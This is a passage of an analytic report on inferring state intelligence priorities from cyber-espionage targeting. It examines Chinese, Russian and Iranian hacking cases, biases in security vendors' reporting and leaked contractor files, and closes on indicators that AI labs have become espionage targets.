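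The evidence that Chinese hackers began targeting Russia in the first weeks is weaker. Secureworks' *BRONZE PRESIDENT Targets Russian Speakers with Updated PlugX* examined a malicious file whose Russian name referred to a border guard unit in Blagoveshchensk, on the Chinese frontier, and suggested that the group had received "updated tasking". Secureworks identified no victim and inferred the target from the file's name. The document it displayed was in English and dealt with migrants and European sanctions on Belarus, and the files were in a server folder called "eu". The hackers may have been targeting Russian officers, or they may have reused material from the European campaign under a Russian name.

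Check Point Research's *Twisted Panda* (2022) identified Russian victims, which were research institutes belonging to the state defence conglomerate Rostec. The institutes received emails about Western sanctions, but Check Point found that the operation had been running since at least July 2021, so the sanctions were only a new lure.

A clearer change came in May 2022, when Chinese hacking of Russian agencies and defence companies increased sharply, according to a New York Times report summarised in Brovko's *Chinese hackers steal Russian military secrets despite Putin and Xiʼs ʼboundless partnershipʼ*. The hackers were after Russia's experience of modern combat and of Western weapons. Russia had little such experience in February, so part of the lag, as with vaccine research in 2020, was the time it took for there to be anything worth stealing.

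The war does not easily explain TA416's later movements. The group largely left Europe in mid-2023, while the fighting went on, and spent two years mainly on Southeast Asia, Taiwan and Mongolia. According to CyberScoop's *European-Chinese geopolitical issues drive renewed cyberespionage campaign* (2026), it returned immediately after the EU–China summit of July 2025, amid disputes over trade, rare earths and the war. Kelly said the reason for the return was hard to pinpoint. The hackers came back too late to learn the Europeans' negotiating position before the summit. They may have been trying to find out what the Europeans would do next, or the timing may be a coincidence.

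### The trade talks of 2025

In September 2024 TA415, a Chinese group also known as APT41, was targeting aerospace, chemical, insurance and manufacturing companies. In July and August 2025 it was emailing American specialists in trade, economic policy and relations with China. Proofpoint's *Going Underground* describes emails that invited them to a closed briefing by the US-China Business Council, and others that impersonated John Moolenaar, chair of the House committee on China, and asked for comments on a draft sanctions law. According to US indictments, the group is a private contractor in Chengdu.

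The recipients of the emails are better evidence of the hackers' aims than the subject is. Axios' *Chinese cyber spies impersonated key U.S. lawmaker* lists government agencies, business groups, Washington law firms, think tanks and at least one foreign government, all places where someone might know what the United States would accept in the negotiations. These targets were a large change from insurers and chemical companies. Proofpoint thought the group was probably collecting intelligence on the future of US–China economic relations, but added that the reasons for such shifts are "frequently opaque".

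The lag is hard to measure because trade talks have no single starting date. The hackers sent the Moolenaar emails shortly before a round of talks in Sweden in late July, so the lag is negative if counted from that round. It is seven to twelve weeks if counted from the first round, in Geneva in May. SecureWorld's *China-Linked APT41 Targets U.S. Trade Policy Stakeholders in Cyber Espionage* mentions an earlier attempt, in January 2025, to steal passwords from the staff of Moolenaar's committee. If the same intelligence requirement prompted both, the summer emails were an increase in an existing effort.

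Hacking has followed trade disputes much more quickly in some reported cases. Unit 42, the research arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, tracked a group in Asia that broke into at least 70 organisations in 37 countries in a year. It first saw malicious traffic leaving Mexican ministries within 24 hours of news about an investigation into Mexico's planned tariffs. It also thought the group had probably hacked a Venezuelan computer maker as early as 4 January 2026, the day after US forces captured the country's president.

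With so many victims, chance would produce some matches like these. Suppose each country has one event a month that an analyst might find relevant. Those event days and the days after them make up about 7 per cent of the year, so if the group broke into one organisation in each of the 37 countries on a random date, two or three of the break-ins would fall on the day of an event or the day after. The Mexican match is weaker still, because traffic leaving a ministry means the hackers were already inside, perhaps for some time.

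The Venezuelan match is better, since the event was exceptional and the group probed at least 140 government addresses in the following days. A Czech match is also better, though slower. The group scanned Czech government networks in the weeks after President Petr Pavel met the Dalai Lama in August 2025. When a Tibetan news source reported in November that Pavel would be a patron of the Dalai Lama's birthday gala, the group scanned again, concentrating on the president's website.

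### Taiwan's chip industry

Between March and June 2025, three Chinese groups sent deceptive emails to Taiwan's semiconductor industry and the people who study it. One posed as a graduate student looking for a job and wrote to recruiters at companies that make, package and test chips. Another proposed a collaboration to analysts at large investment banks who covered Taiwanese technology. A third tried to steal passwords at a chip company. Proofpoint's *Phish and Chips* contrasts these campaigns with the "sporadic" targeting of the industry that Proofpoint had seen before. Proofpoint had also never seen some of the victims targeted, according to Kelly, quoted in Tech Wire Asia (2025).

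Proofpoint attributed the increase to China's wish to make its own chips, which successive Five-Year Plans had emphasised and export controls had made more urgent. This explanation is plausible, but it gives no clear date from which to measure the lag. The lag to March 2025 is four years if measured from the Five-Year Plan then in force, 29 months from the sweeping US export controls of October 2022, and three months from the tighter controls of December 2024. The December controls probably came too late to be the trigger, because a Chinese group had approached the legal staff of a Taiwanese chip company in October 2024, and the hackers who were stealing passwords in March had already tried the same company in November.

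One Chinese group targeted the computer of a leading researcher at a semiconductor company in 2012. By 2025, chips had been a standing intelligence requirement for more than a decade. Only the number of campaigns that Proofpoint could see changed that year.

Part of that change may be a change of method. Proofpoint noted that many established Chinese groups had moved from email to breaking in through network equipment, while new groups had started to use email. If a contractor that sends emails took over from a unit that exploits routers, an email security company like Proofpoint would see more attacks on chip companies even if China's interest in them stayed the same. This is a realistic possibility because the password thieves used the same infrastructure that the Citizen Lab linked to a probable contractor with several customers. Testing it would require comparing the email counts with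 break-ins through network equipment at the same companies.

### The 2015 agreement between Xi and Obama

On 25 September 2015 Xi Jinping and Barack Obama agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for its companies' advantage. The agreement did not cover other espionage. Nine months later FireEye published a count of break-ins by 72 groups it suspected of being based in China or serving its interests. FCW's *Chinese cyber espionage drops steadily, report says* (2016) reports that the monthly total fell from more than 70 in April 2014 to fewer than five in May 2016. Security executives and government advisers concluded that China seemed to be keeping its promise, according to Fortune's *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016).

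The dates don't fit that conclusion well. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) found that the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The numbers fell further before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2015, and China may have arranged that drop to avoid embarrassment.

The count has two weaknesses. First, FireEye counted *active* intrusions, so one that lasted six months appears in six monthly totals. This explains how a monthly total could exceed 70 when FireEye identified only 262 break-ins in more than three years, and it makes the count fall more slowly than the number of new break-ins. Second, the last few months are incomplete, because FireEye published in June 2016, before many of that spring's victims could have noticed the break-ins. The fall to fewer than five is therefore probably exaggerated, though late discovery can't explain a decline that started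 two years earlier.

Several other explanations compete with the agreement:

- *American pressure.* On 19 May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese army officers with hacking companies, and in 2015 it threatened sanctions. The charges came just before the decline.
- *Reform in China.* Xi was centralising control of hacking and punishing officials who used state resources for their own ends. Fewer army hackers earning money on the side would mean fewer break-ins at companies, with no change in what the government wanted to know.
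- *Better concealment.* Other reports followed Mandiant's on APT1. One group replaced many of its tools after a report in late 2014, and a group that hides better drops out of the count.
- *Other victims.* A researcher at the Russian security company Kaspersky, quoted in Gadgets 360 (2016), had seen a flurry of Chinese espionage against Russia, India, Japan and South Korea since late 2015. One group had apparently given up on American energy companies and turned to Russian officials and diplomats.

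The move to other victims came too late to have started the decline but may have deepened it. American pressure best fits the date the decline began, and FireEye attributed the decline to a mixture of pressure, exposure and reform. The agreement may have helped keep the numbers down afterwards, but we can't use FireEye's count to separate its effect from the effects of those three factors.

The fall in break-ins is also poor evidence that China had lost interest in foreign technology. Thirteen groups broke into companies in the United States, Europe and Japan between September 2015 and June 2016. In April and May 2016, three of them got into four firms that made chips or the chemicals used to make them, although FireEye saw no data leave. Another group returned to an American software company in early 2016 and looked at files on a navigation project that it had collected in 2014, again without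 copying them out. The hackers may have been obeying a new restriction, or FireEye may have caught them before they finished. Navigation technology also has military uses, so stealing it would not necessarily have broken the agreement.

A government can keep a requirement and change how it tries to meet it, as the Soviet list-makers did. The 2015 case shows how quickly China reduced a kind of hacking that had begun to harm its interests. China may be able to retask its hackers much faster or slower than that.

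### Does the subject determine the speed?

The cases with measurable lags differ in two ways: in what the hackers wanted, and in whether the trigger was sudden.

| | Sudden trigger | Gradual trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Political subject | Three days to about a week (Iran war) | Seven to twelve weeks (trade talks) |
| Technical or military subject | 25 to 50 days (Chinese hacking of pandemic research); two to three months (Russian military secrets) | Three months to four years (Taiwan's chips) |

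In both columns the technical subject took longer, which supports the idea that political collection shifts faster. This makes sense because embassies already write to each other about the news, so a group that spies on diplomats needs only new addresses and a new subject line. A group that moves to chips or weapons also needs technical knowledge.

But hackers also respond more slowly to gradual triggers than to sudden ones, whatever the subject. They took longer to start targeting trade negotiators, a political target, than vaccine companies, a technical one. Analysts may also be measuring different things. For the Iran war they dated the first email to a new kind of victim, while for chips they dated a rise in the number of campaigns, which takes longer to detect.

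Each cell in the table has only one or two cases, so one new case could reverse the comparison. Nearly all the cases are Chinese, and many of the dates come from Proofpoint. For now, it is reasonable to expect targeting of political subjects to change within days of a sudden crisis, but the estimate of months for technical subjects is closer to a guess.

Analysts are also much more likely to notice fast shifts. When a war starts, they search that week's emails for anything connected with it, and a lure about the war makes the connection obvious. If a group takes eight months to change its targets, hardly anyone will link the change to the war. Suppose that 20 groups receive a new requirement on the first day of a war and send their first emails at even intervals over the next 100 days. A report covering only the first 10 days will include two of them, with an average lag of about a week,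 although the true average is around 50 days.

Proofpoint's report on the Iran war stopped at about that point and didn't mention TA416's move to the Middle East. The company described that move in a report of 1 April, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hackers Target European Governments in Espionage Campaigns* (2026). Neither report gives the number of groups that kept their usual targets after the strikes, so the share of groups that a war redirects remains unknown.

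## How often are such readings wrong, and why?

Nobody seems to have published an error rate for inferring intelligence priorities from hacking. Analysts have made hundreds of judgements about what hackers wanted, but governments almost never release the orders that would show whether those judgements were right. Leaks and criminal cases since 2024 allow a few checks. In these checks, outside analysts were mostly right about the country and the broad subject, but much less reliable on which office wanted the information and whether anyone had ordered the hack at all.

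### What security companies leave out

A security company sees only the attacks that reach its products or clients, and it publishes only some of those. Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020), in *A tale of two cybers*, tested whether commercial interests affect which attacks companies report. They argued that companies publish free reports largely as advertising, and predicted that these reports would favour unusual techniques, famous attackers and victims who resemble wealthy customers, and neglect attacks on activists and charities.

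One study coded 700 public reports on targeted attacks from 2009 to 2018 by the kind of victim, the victim's location and the suspected attacker. Security companies published 629 of the reports, and independent research centres such as the Citizen Lab published 71. Only 82 of the commercial reports (13 per cent) discussed an attack on civil society, and only 22 made it their main subject. When companies named a government behind such attacks, they named China, Russia or Iran in 35 cases out of 40. The independent centres attributed six attacks to those three countries and 11 to other governments, including Ethiopia and Mexico.

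Nobody knows the true share of attacks that target civil society, so the study can't give it. The independent centres look for attacks on activists, so their reports have the opposite bias, as Maschmeyer and colleagues acknowledged. The companies may also be unable to see many of these attacks, since activists seldom buy their products. Lenny Zeltser, a security executive quoted by Cybersecurity Dive, said that companies sometimes concentrate on what they know best, and that publicly funded organisations should fill any gap. Whether a company can't see an attack or doesn't publish it hardly matters for inferring priorities, because the attack is missing from the record either way.

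The study also comes close to testing a reading of the priorities of APT28, a group run by Russian military intelligence. Researchers had figures on whom it had targeted in two phishing campaigns. Civil society made up 21 per cent of the targets in one, just behind governments at 24 per cent, and 36 per cent in the other, behind the military at 41 per cent. Yet only 15 of the 57 commercial reports on APT28 (26 per cent) mentioned civil society, and only two concentrated on it. A report covering ten random targets from the first campaign would have about a 90 per cent chance of including at least one from civil society. Real reports often cover a single operation against one kind of victim, so the expected figure is lower, but 26 per cent still looks like serious under-reporting. Anyone who relied on these reports would have ranked civil society much too low among APT28's targets.

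A difference in publication rates can badly distort the picture. If a group divides its attacks equally between activists and businesses, and the public learns of 2 per cent of the attacks on activists and 20 per cent of those on businesses, activists will make up only 9 per cent of the published cases. Correcting for this would require both percentages, which nobody has. Changes over time are safer evidence, because a steady bias affects earlier and later counts equally. Analysts can also combine sources that miss different cases. Maschmeyer and colleagues, for example, used records from a helpline for activists, which had received many reports from countries that security companies hardly covered.

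But the bias can change over time. One security company published its first report on APT28's phishing the day after another company had revealed the group's break-in at the Democratic National Committee. Once a sector is in the news, its members search their networks, and security companies publish findings they might otherwise have kept private. In the earlier example of monthly counts, a striking rise looked fairly ordinary if the detection rate had doubled. Analysts can check for this by dating attacks from when they happened, not from when someone found them. If a new search turns up as many attacks from two years ago as from last month, the apparent rise probably reflects new attention rather than more hacking. But old logs disappear, so finding few old attacks is weaker evidence of a real increase.

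### Victims nobody ordered

In February 2024 someone anonymously published hundreds of internal files from i-Soon, the Chinese contractor that hacked some victims on request and others on its own initiative. In March 2025, US prosecutors unsealed charges against two police officers and eight people who had worked for the company. The US Department of Justice's *Sealed Indictment* alleges that i-Soon worked with at least 43 bureaus of the Ministry of State Security and the Ministry of Public Security, in at least 31 provinces and municipalities, charging them between about $10,000 and $75,000 for each email inbox it hacked and extra for analysing the contents.

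The indictment describes attacks on 16 victims, counting the US Department of Commerce and its trade agency as one. They can be sorted by what prosecutors allege about the customer:

| Alleged role of the customer | Victims | Number |
|---|---|---|
| A police officer ordered at least one attack | Two newspapers, a news service, a dissident and a human rights group | 5 |
| Police took part in the hack, using i-Soon's software | Another newspaper | 1 |
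| The hackers or their associates had access first and then looked for a buyer | A US religious organisation, a religious leader's office, the New York State Assembly, and the foreign ministries of Taiwan, India and South Korea | 6 |
| No order or buyer mentioned | The US Defense Intelligence Agency, the Department of Commerce, a US research university and Indonesia's foreign ministry | 4 |

Prosecutors describe an order for only five of the 16 victims. That share can't be generalized to all of i-Soon's work, because prosecutors chose the cases and may not know of every order. But according to GPS Daily, the Justice Department also said that the hackers had "targeted victims speculatively" in "many other cases".

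The alleged orders all came from the police, and their five targets were all critics of the Chinese government or people who reported on it. The foreign ministries of Taiwan, India and South Korea look more like targets of state espionage, but an associate of i-Soon supplied the access to them, and a manager then sold it or tried to. An analyst who saw the break-in at Taiwan's foreign ministry would probably have inferred that the Ministry of State Security ordered it. There may have been no such order, but the analyst would have been right about the demand, because the Ministry of State Security bought the access. It particularly wanted the Taiwanese officials' correspondence with the US State Department.

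The hack of the New York State Assembly is weaker evidence of what China wanted. After i-Soon's staff stole emails from the Assembly in July 2022, they tried to interest several branches of the Ministry of State Security in them, using a message that members of a banned religious group had sent to a legislator. They may well have found this selling point only after the theft, and prosecutors don't mention a buyer.

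A speculative hack can also prompt a government requirement. When i-Soon's staff offered access to the US religious organisation's inboxes, at least one ministry responded with "further interest and direction". An analyst who assumed the first break-in was meant to meet an existing requirement would have dated the requirement too early.

The research university case is a reason for caution about the pandemic cases. From February to April 2020, i-Soon got into at least 21 user accounts at the university and compromised a web server belonging to a health sciences centre. The dates and the victim fit a requirement for Covid-19 research almost perfectly, and Xu Zewei was allegedly stealing such research from another American university in the same months. But prosecutors don't say what i-Soon took from the university or whether anyone had asked for it, so the case is at most suggestive evidence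 of such a requirement.

Dakota Cary, a China specialist at the security company SentinelOne, told Krebs on Security (2024) that the leak showed "how government targeting requirements drive a competitive marketplace" of hackers for hire. The Day's *Leaked files from Chinese firm show vast international hacking effort* (2024) describes companies competing for contracts by promising ever more access. Contractors in such a market can still hack speculatively, because they learn from past sales what bureaus will buy. Their choices of target are therefore poor evidence of a new requirement or its date.

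The bureaus sometimes operate independently, so even a real order may not reflect a national priority. One of the charged officers worked in Chengdu and the other in Shenzhen. Police in those cities may have wanted a dissident's emails for a local investigation. Analysts can give more weight to victims whom hackers pursue repeatedly, as i-Soon pursued the dissident between 2017 and 2019. They can also check whether several unrelated groups have started targeting the same new kind of victim, because several contractors are less likely to make the same bad guess.

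### Flaws that choose the victims

When hackers exploit a flaw in common software wherever they find it, the list of victims mostly reflects who bought the software and failed to update it.

For example, suppose that 20,000 mail servers have the same flaw and that 2 per cent of them belong to energy companies. Hackers who break into 5,000 at random will hit about 100 energy companies. A headline about 100 hacked energy companies would be accurate, but it wouldn't be evidence that the hackers were interested in energy. If they then install a second, more capable program on 60 of the servers, about one of those would belong to an energy company by chance. If 15 of the 60 do, the hackers very probably chose them. Analysts can therefore learn more about hackers' interests by comparing the victims they kept with all those available to them than by counting victims.

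Documents leaked in October 2025 from Charming Kitten, the Iranian group that Proofpoint calls TA453, show this narrowing from the hackers' side. DomainTools' *APT35 Internal Leak of Hacking Campaigns* (2025) describes how the group scanned the whole internet for vulnerable machines, then reduced the results to target lists by country and sector. Its staff recorded which servers they had got into and which attempts had failed. The shorter lists, including the failed attempts, are much better evidence of an intelligence requirement than the broad scans, which are nearly worthless for this purpose.

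The shorter lists can also mislead. Staff filed monthly reports on their hours, completed tasks and phishing success, and DomainTools infers that these performance targets pushed them towards volume. Someone who has to report a certain number of stolen passwords has a reason to take easy ones. A hacked inbox also supplies the next victims, so some people are on the list only because they once emailed an earlier victim. Iran International, a Persian-language broadcaster critical of Iran's government, describes one report in *Charming Kitten exposed* in which a hacker goes through a victim's correspondence and suggests which contacts to examine next.

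Analysts may also misidentify the victim. DomainTools matched IP addresses in the Iranian files to companies such as Türk Telekom and suggested that the hackers wanted a view of Turkish communications. But an IP address registered to an internet provider often serves one of its customers. If the mail server belonged to a customer, the provider's importance to Turkey wouldn't explain why the hackers wanted the server.

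Some groups work this way most of the time. The threat intelligence company Recorded Future (2025) describes RedNovember, a Chinese state group that exploits internet-facing devices at governments, international bodies and companies around the world. For such groups, a list of victims' sectors is a poor guide to what the customer wants. Analysts would learn more from what the hackers did after getting in, such as whose mail they read, but victims rarely publish this.

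### What silence means

A lack of known attacks on an industry is often weak evidence that a state has no interest in it. The Record's *Cyber-Espionage Attacks Disproportionately Target These Industries* (2020) reports on seven years of cases collected by the telecommunications company Verizon. The public sector accounted for 31 per cent of espionage incidents and manufacturing for 22 per cent, while healthcare was missing from the list of main targets. Verizon published this in November 2020, after several governments had accused foreign hackers of stealing medical research. Healthcare may be missing partly because of how victims are classified, since a drug company can count as a manufacturer and a university laboratory as education. Verizon also warned that many espionage attacks go undetected and that an industry that seems untouched may already have been a target.

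How much an analyst can learn from seeing no attack depends on the chance of seeing one if it happened. Suppose an analyst thinks a state is equally likely to have or not have a requirement about a company. Without the requirement, there is still a 5 per cent chance of seeing an attack within a year. If the requirement would produce a visible attack 30 per cent of the time, a quiet year lowers the estimated chance that the requirement exists from 50 to 42 per cent. If it would produce one 90 per cent of the time, a quiet year lowers that chance to under 10 per cent. Few analysts see any sector well enough to justify the second calculation.

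States can also collect intelligence without hacking, and a security company watching a target's email accounts would not see it. Some items on the Soviet lists, for example, were assigned to the trade ministry. The Iranian files contain more recent examples. According to Iran International, the unit behind Charming Kitten, Department 40 of the Revolutionary Guards' counterintelligence arm, had drone footage of the British embassy's garden in Tehran. It also spied on international nuclear inspectors in Iran and worked on equipping three other embassies for surveillance.

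Hackers can also pursue a target indirectly. After failing to reach police records in the United Arab Emirates, the same unit attacked a contractor that worked with the police. An outside analyst who knew only about the second attack would have recorded an interest in a technology supplier but not in the police. Analysts can reduce this error by asking what each victim has access to and by counting a sector's suppliers as part of the sector.

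A state can also get information from insiders, who can copy files without leaving signs of an intrusion, or through purchases, which may leave only an invoice. Analysts who want to interpret a lack of observed hacking therefore also need evidence about employees, acquisitions and research partnerships. Without that evidence, it is more honest to report that they saw no hacking than that the state has no interest.

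### Deliberate deception

Documented deceptions mostly concern the hackers' identity. Moses Staff, which appeared in 2021, presented itself as a group of activists hostile to Israel. It published stolen Israeli data and encrypted victims' machines, but left political statements instead of ransom demands. DomainTools' *The APT35 Dump Episode 4* (2025) found Moses Staff's web address in a leaked list of purchases by the Iranian group Charming Kitten, and the same email accounts in both groups' records. Some security companies had already connected Moses Staff with Iran, so the disguise had partly failed before the leak. The Bitcoin payments in the leaked files begin only in October 2023, so they are weak evidence of who ran the operation in its first two years.

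An analyst who believed that Moses Staff was a group of angry volunteers would have left its thefts from Israeli defence companies out of any estimate of what Iran wanted. An analyst who attributed the thefts to Iran could make the opposite mistake and read too much into them. Moses Staff published much of what it took, so it may have chosen some victims for their propaganda value, and a break-in intended to humiliate Israel reveals little about which information Iran needed.

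Department 40 also ran websites that invited Iranians to spy for Israel. According to Iran International, the aim was to catch those who were willing. Someone who judged these sites by their content would have wrongly attributed them to Israel.

US prosecutors say that China's ministries used private companies partly to hide their own involvement in hacking. In its written rules for phishing, the Chinese contractor i-Soon told employees to chat with a target before sending a link and warned that "the purpose should not be so obvious". A lure written to follow that warning would be especially poor evidence of what the customer wanted.

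A state could also try to create a false impression of its priorities by attacking companies it didn't care about. Doing this well would take considerable resources, because hackers who spend months in a decoy company's network aren't available for real work, and each attack may expose their tools. Using a false name or a misleading lure takes almost no effort. Analysts can therefore trust evidence roughly in proportion to the resources needed to fake it. Long, repeated efforts to reach a particular person's files are much stronger evidence than anything written in an email. Analysts also need to consider whether the hackers expected to be caught. A group that publishes its thefts wants an audience, so it can stage its choice of victims more easily than a group that tries to stay hidden.

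### What the i-Soon files confirmed

Leaked documents let analysts check their earlier conclusions against an insider's record. The i-Soon leak supported earlier conclusions about who was behind the hacking. Recorded Future's *Attributing I-SOON* connected i-Soon with RedAlpha, RedHotel and POISON CARP, three groups that researchers already considered Chinese and state-sponsored. The Record reported that the FBI also linked the company to RedHotel, which other researchers call Aquatic Panda or Charcoal Typhoon. According to the security company HarfangLab, the blog Natto Thoughts had studied i-Soon's connections with the APT41 network in October 2023, four months before the leak.

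The match is looser on priorities. In *The i-Soon-Leaks, part 1*, Germany's domestic intelligence service, the BfV, found that the services i-Soon offered matched the interests people already ascribed to Chinese state hackers, such as foreign, security and economic policy. Nearly every foreign intelligence service has those interests, so the agreement is hardly more impressive than APT1's match with the Five-Year Plan. SentinelLabs also thought, in *Unmasking I-Soon* (2024), that the files confirmed public threat intelligence, although their authenticity had not yet been established when it wrote.

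The files were more informative about the balance between subjects. The R Street Institute's *What to Think About the I-Soon Chinese Hacker Contractor Leak* describes contracts for monitoring dissent at home and among Chinese communities abroad, and for spying on neighbouring countries. The Citizen Lab and other independent researchers had documented attacks on activists for years, but someone who relied on commercial reports would have underestimated this work, as one would expect from the 2020 study.

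Outsiders had also not known clearly who the customers were. One company supplied dozens of bureaus, and its activity had appeared under several group names. Data from one theft could go to more than one office. Prosecutors allege that i-Soon gave emails from a Hong Kong newspaper executive to the police in February 2017 and sent data from the same account to the Ministry of State Security in May.

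The indictment gives unusually precise dates for one theft. On about 5 May 2017, a police officer gave i-Soon the administrator's password for a New York newspaper's website, and by about 9 May a hacker had taken emails from its chief editor and a vice president. The same officer had ordered an attack on the website the previous December, so the interval of about four days, though short, doesn't measure how long it takes to switch hackers to a new target.

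### What the Iranian files confirmed

The best test of a specific reading comes from Charming Kitten. In December 2022, Proofpoint's *Would’ve, Could’ve, Should’ve…Did* described victims outside the group's usual targets of academics, diplomats, journalists and dissidents. They included medical researchers, travel agencies in Tehran, an aerospace engineer and a Florida estate agent selling homes near the US military's Middle East headquarters. Proofpoint concluded with moderate confidence that the group had a flexible mandate to meet the Revolutionary Guards' changing requirements. It also thought part of the group might be supporting kidnappings or killings.

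The leaked papers strongly support the second conclusion. According to Iran International, one section of Department 40 had a written duty to collect intelligence for assassination operations. Its database, Kashef, combined phone records, flight histories and locations so agents could trace people. The papers describe it as a tool for overseas operations by the Quds Force and others. Proofpoint had named the Quds Force, a branch of the Guards, as a possible partner.

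Even so, this was only partly a success for reading priorities from victims, because the victims alone would have supported a much less confident conclusion. Proofpoint had help from a public Israeli warning about kidnapping attempts and from a US murder-for-hire case, both of which probably drew on secret intelligence. It had also seen the hackers send a threatening message to a former member of the Israeli military.

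In 2022 Proofpoint suggested that the hackers targeting travel agencies wanted to follow Iranians' movements. The leak makes this more plausible, because it showed that the unit had also taken data from the airlines FlyDubai and EgyptAir. Hackers may target airlines, phone companies and travel agencies for data about their customers. Recorded Future found the same pattern at i-Soon, where hackers stole telecommunications data to track individuals. An analyst who identified these victims correctly but inferred an interest in aviation or phone networks would have misread the intelligence requirement.

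This may also apply to medicine. Department 40 targeted clinics in Turkey that treated Israelis, apparently to find those patients, since the same unit was collecting intelligence for attacks on Israelis. That doesn't explain the medical victims Proofpoint reported, who were specialists in genetics, neurology, cancer and organ replacement. But it suggests that hackers who attack medical organisations may be looking for patients, which few people would have considered in 2020, when nearly everyone assumed they wanted research.

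Earlier views of the group were also too narrow. Iran International says that outsiders had believed its activity was limited to phishing. That overstates the error, because in 2022 Proofpoint had already described the group's use of malware. But the telecommunications companies, customs agencies and foreign ministries on the leaked lists are very different from the journalists and dissidents with whom people mainly associated Charming Kitten. An email security company would see more of the phishing than of the attacks on mail servers. Proofpoint acknowledged that companies with different telemetry find it hard even to agree on the group's boundaries, and it divided the group into about six subgroups.

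The files have gaps too. CloudSEK, a security company, considers the leak authentic, partly because the source code matches malware that another company analysed in 2023, but warns that parts remain unverified. It also says the hackers and the people planning violence may have chosen similar targets because they shared standing priorities, without one formally passing targets to the other. The claim that Department 40 helped prepare an alleged plot to kill Israelis in Istanbul in 2022 comes from an anonymous source, and the documents don't mention the plot.

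### Why Knownsec is a poor test

Knownsec is a Beijing security company known abroad for ZoomEye, a search engine for internet-connected devices. Risky Bulletin's *Another Chinese security firm has its data leaked* reports that someone published more than 12,000 of its internal documents in November 2025, the newest from 2023. In *Alleged Knownsec Data Leak*, KELA examined the full set and found links to the Ministry of Public Security.

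One database in the files covers 24,241 organisations and nearly 379 million internet addresses in 26 regions. It mostly records which systems exist and who owns them. DomainTools' *The KnownSec Leak* (2026) goes further than this evidence when it calls the database an engine for prioritising foreign targets and emphasises the prominence of Taiwan. StealthMole's *KnownSec Leak* (2025) counts 55 Indian organisations with 62,723 addresses, sorted into sectors such as finance, energy and healthcare. The list would help anyone planning an attack on India, but it contains no order to attack. Western companies map the internet in much the same way.

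DomainTools also had only 65 documents, about half a per cent of the leak, and somebody else had chosen which to upload. If that person wanted attention, documents about Taiwan would have been an obvious choice, so the sample may have the same kind of bias as the commercial reports.

A separate list of 80 organisations from which Knownsec had collected data is better evidence. The data reportedly included 95 gigabytes of Indian immigration records, 3 terabytes of South Korean call records and 459 gigabytes of Taiwanese road plans. But Risky Bulletin suggests that much of it came from servers their owners had left exposed. Call and immigration records would help a police or intelligence service trace people, as in the other two leaks, but Knownsec may have taken them mainly because they were easy to get. Without evidence that anyone ordered or bought the data, this leak neither confirms nor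 refutes earlier readings of China's priorities.

### How to score the readings

Three leaks and a handful of court cases are not a representative sample. A proper test would start with all the judgements that a few companies had published before a leak, including the unremarkable ones. Researchers would turn each into a claim that documents could disprove, such as "by June 2022 this group had orders to collect information on travellers". Other people who had not seen the claims would extract orders, customers and dates from the leaked files, and someone else would compare the claims with what they found.

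Each claim also needs a probability, which is awkward because "moderate confidence" is not a number. Companies could supply their own figures, or researchers could try several. They could then calculate the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the probability and the result, where a result counts as 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false:

Brier score = average of (probability − result)²

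Lower scores are better. An analyst who gives three claims probabilities of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and is wrong only about the last, scores (0.01 + 0.09 + 0.36) / 3, or about 0.15. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. A harder test would be to compare analysts with someone who knows only the hackers' country and always guesses dissidents and neighbouring foreign ministries. That person might do rather well for Chinese contractors, and analysts who couldn't beat the guess would be adding little by studying the victims.

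Researchers would have to score the parts of a reading separately, since an analyst can be right about the subject but wrong about the customer or the date. They should also treat many unconfirmed claims as unknown, not false. If a leak contains a third of a unit's orders, two-thirds of the correct readings will have no support in it. This problem is smaller where the documents are complete on a narrow point, such as a department's written duties.

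There would probably be few usable claims at first. If 14 out of 20 proved correct, the success rate would be 70 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 46 to 88 per cent. Researchers might add dated cases by comparing Charming Kitten's daily reports with the dates on which outsiders saw the same campaigns. Companies could also make the next test easier by recording their judgements now, with probabilities and the evidence behind them, and publishing them when a leak or a trial reveals the orders.

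## Which signals would show that AI labs had become a priority target?

A judgement is easier to score fairly if the analyst wrote down in advance what would count as evidence for it. AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, are a good subject for such a list because several governments have obvious reasons to want what the labs hold, and outsiders don't know how high those governments rank it.

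A state has made AI labs a *priority target* if it has given several units or contractors a lasting requirement to gather intelligence on them, and keeps paying for the work after the easy attempts fail. Some hacking of labs is routine, because a large technology company will attract some state hackers whatever their governments' priorities are. For example, a contractor might probe a lab in the hope of selling its files, and a group that collects business data might have labs among its hundreds of victims.

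### Four aims with different victims

A government may only want to follow AI policy, for example to learn whether another country will tighten its limits on chip exports. Its hackers would then target officials, legislators' staff, think tanks and the labs' own lobbyists and lawyers, and would not need to break into research servers.

A second aim is to learn research methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. A state short of chips could therefore gain a lot from a lab's methods. They are spread across code, documents, chat messages and people's memories, so the possible victims include most of the lab's researchers, its former employees and the companies that supply its software.

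Stealing *model weights*, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, is a narrower task. Anyone who has the weights can run a copy of the model. The weights fill terabytes and are kept mainly in data centres. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker said that researchers sometimes still kept them on laptops. The likely victims are the engineers who can access the weights and the companies that run the data centres.

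Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that stolen weights are useful immediately, while a stolen method can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. But the thief needs enough chips, data and engineers to use the method. A country with a strong AI industry might therefore prefer to steal methods, and a country without one might prefer weights.

The fourth aim is to use or disrupt a lab's systems. Hackers might steal a customer's account to use a model, or attack a data centre to shut it down. This aim also covers *distillation*, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Distillation requires only a way to send the stronger model many questions, so it leaves its traces in customer accounts and payment records.

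Hackers have tended to turn to political subjects faster than to technical ones, so their emails to AI policy specialists may well be the first sign anyone notices. Those emails would be good evidence that a government was following AI policy but almost no evidence that it was trying to steal model weights, so analysts need a separate probability for each aim.

### How warning indicators work

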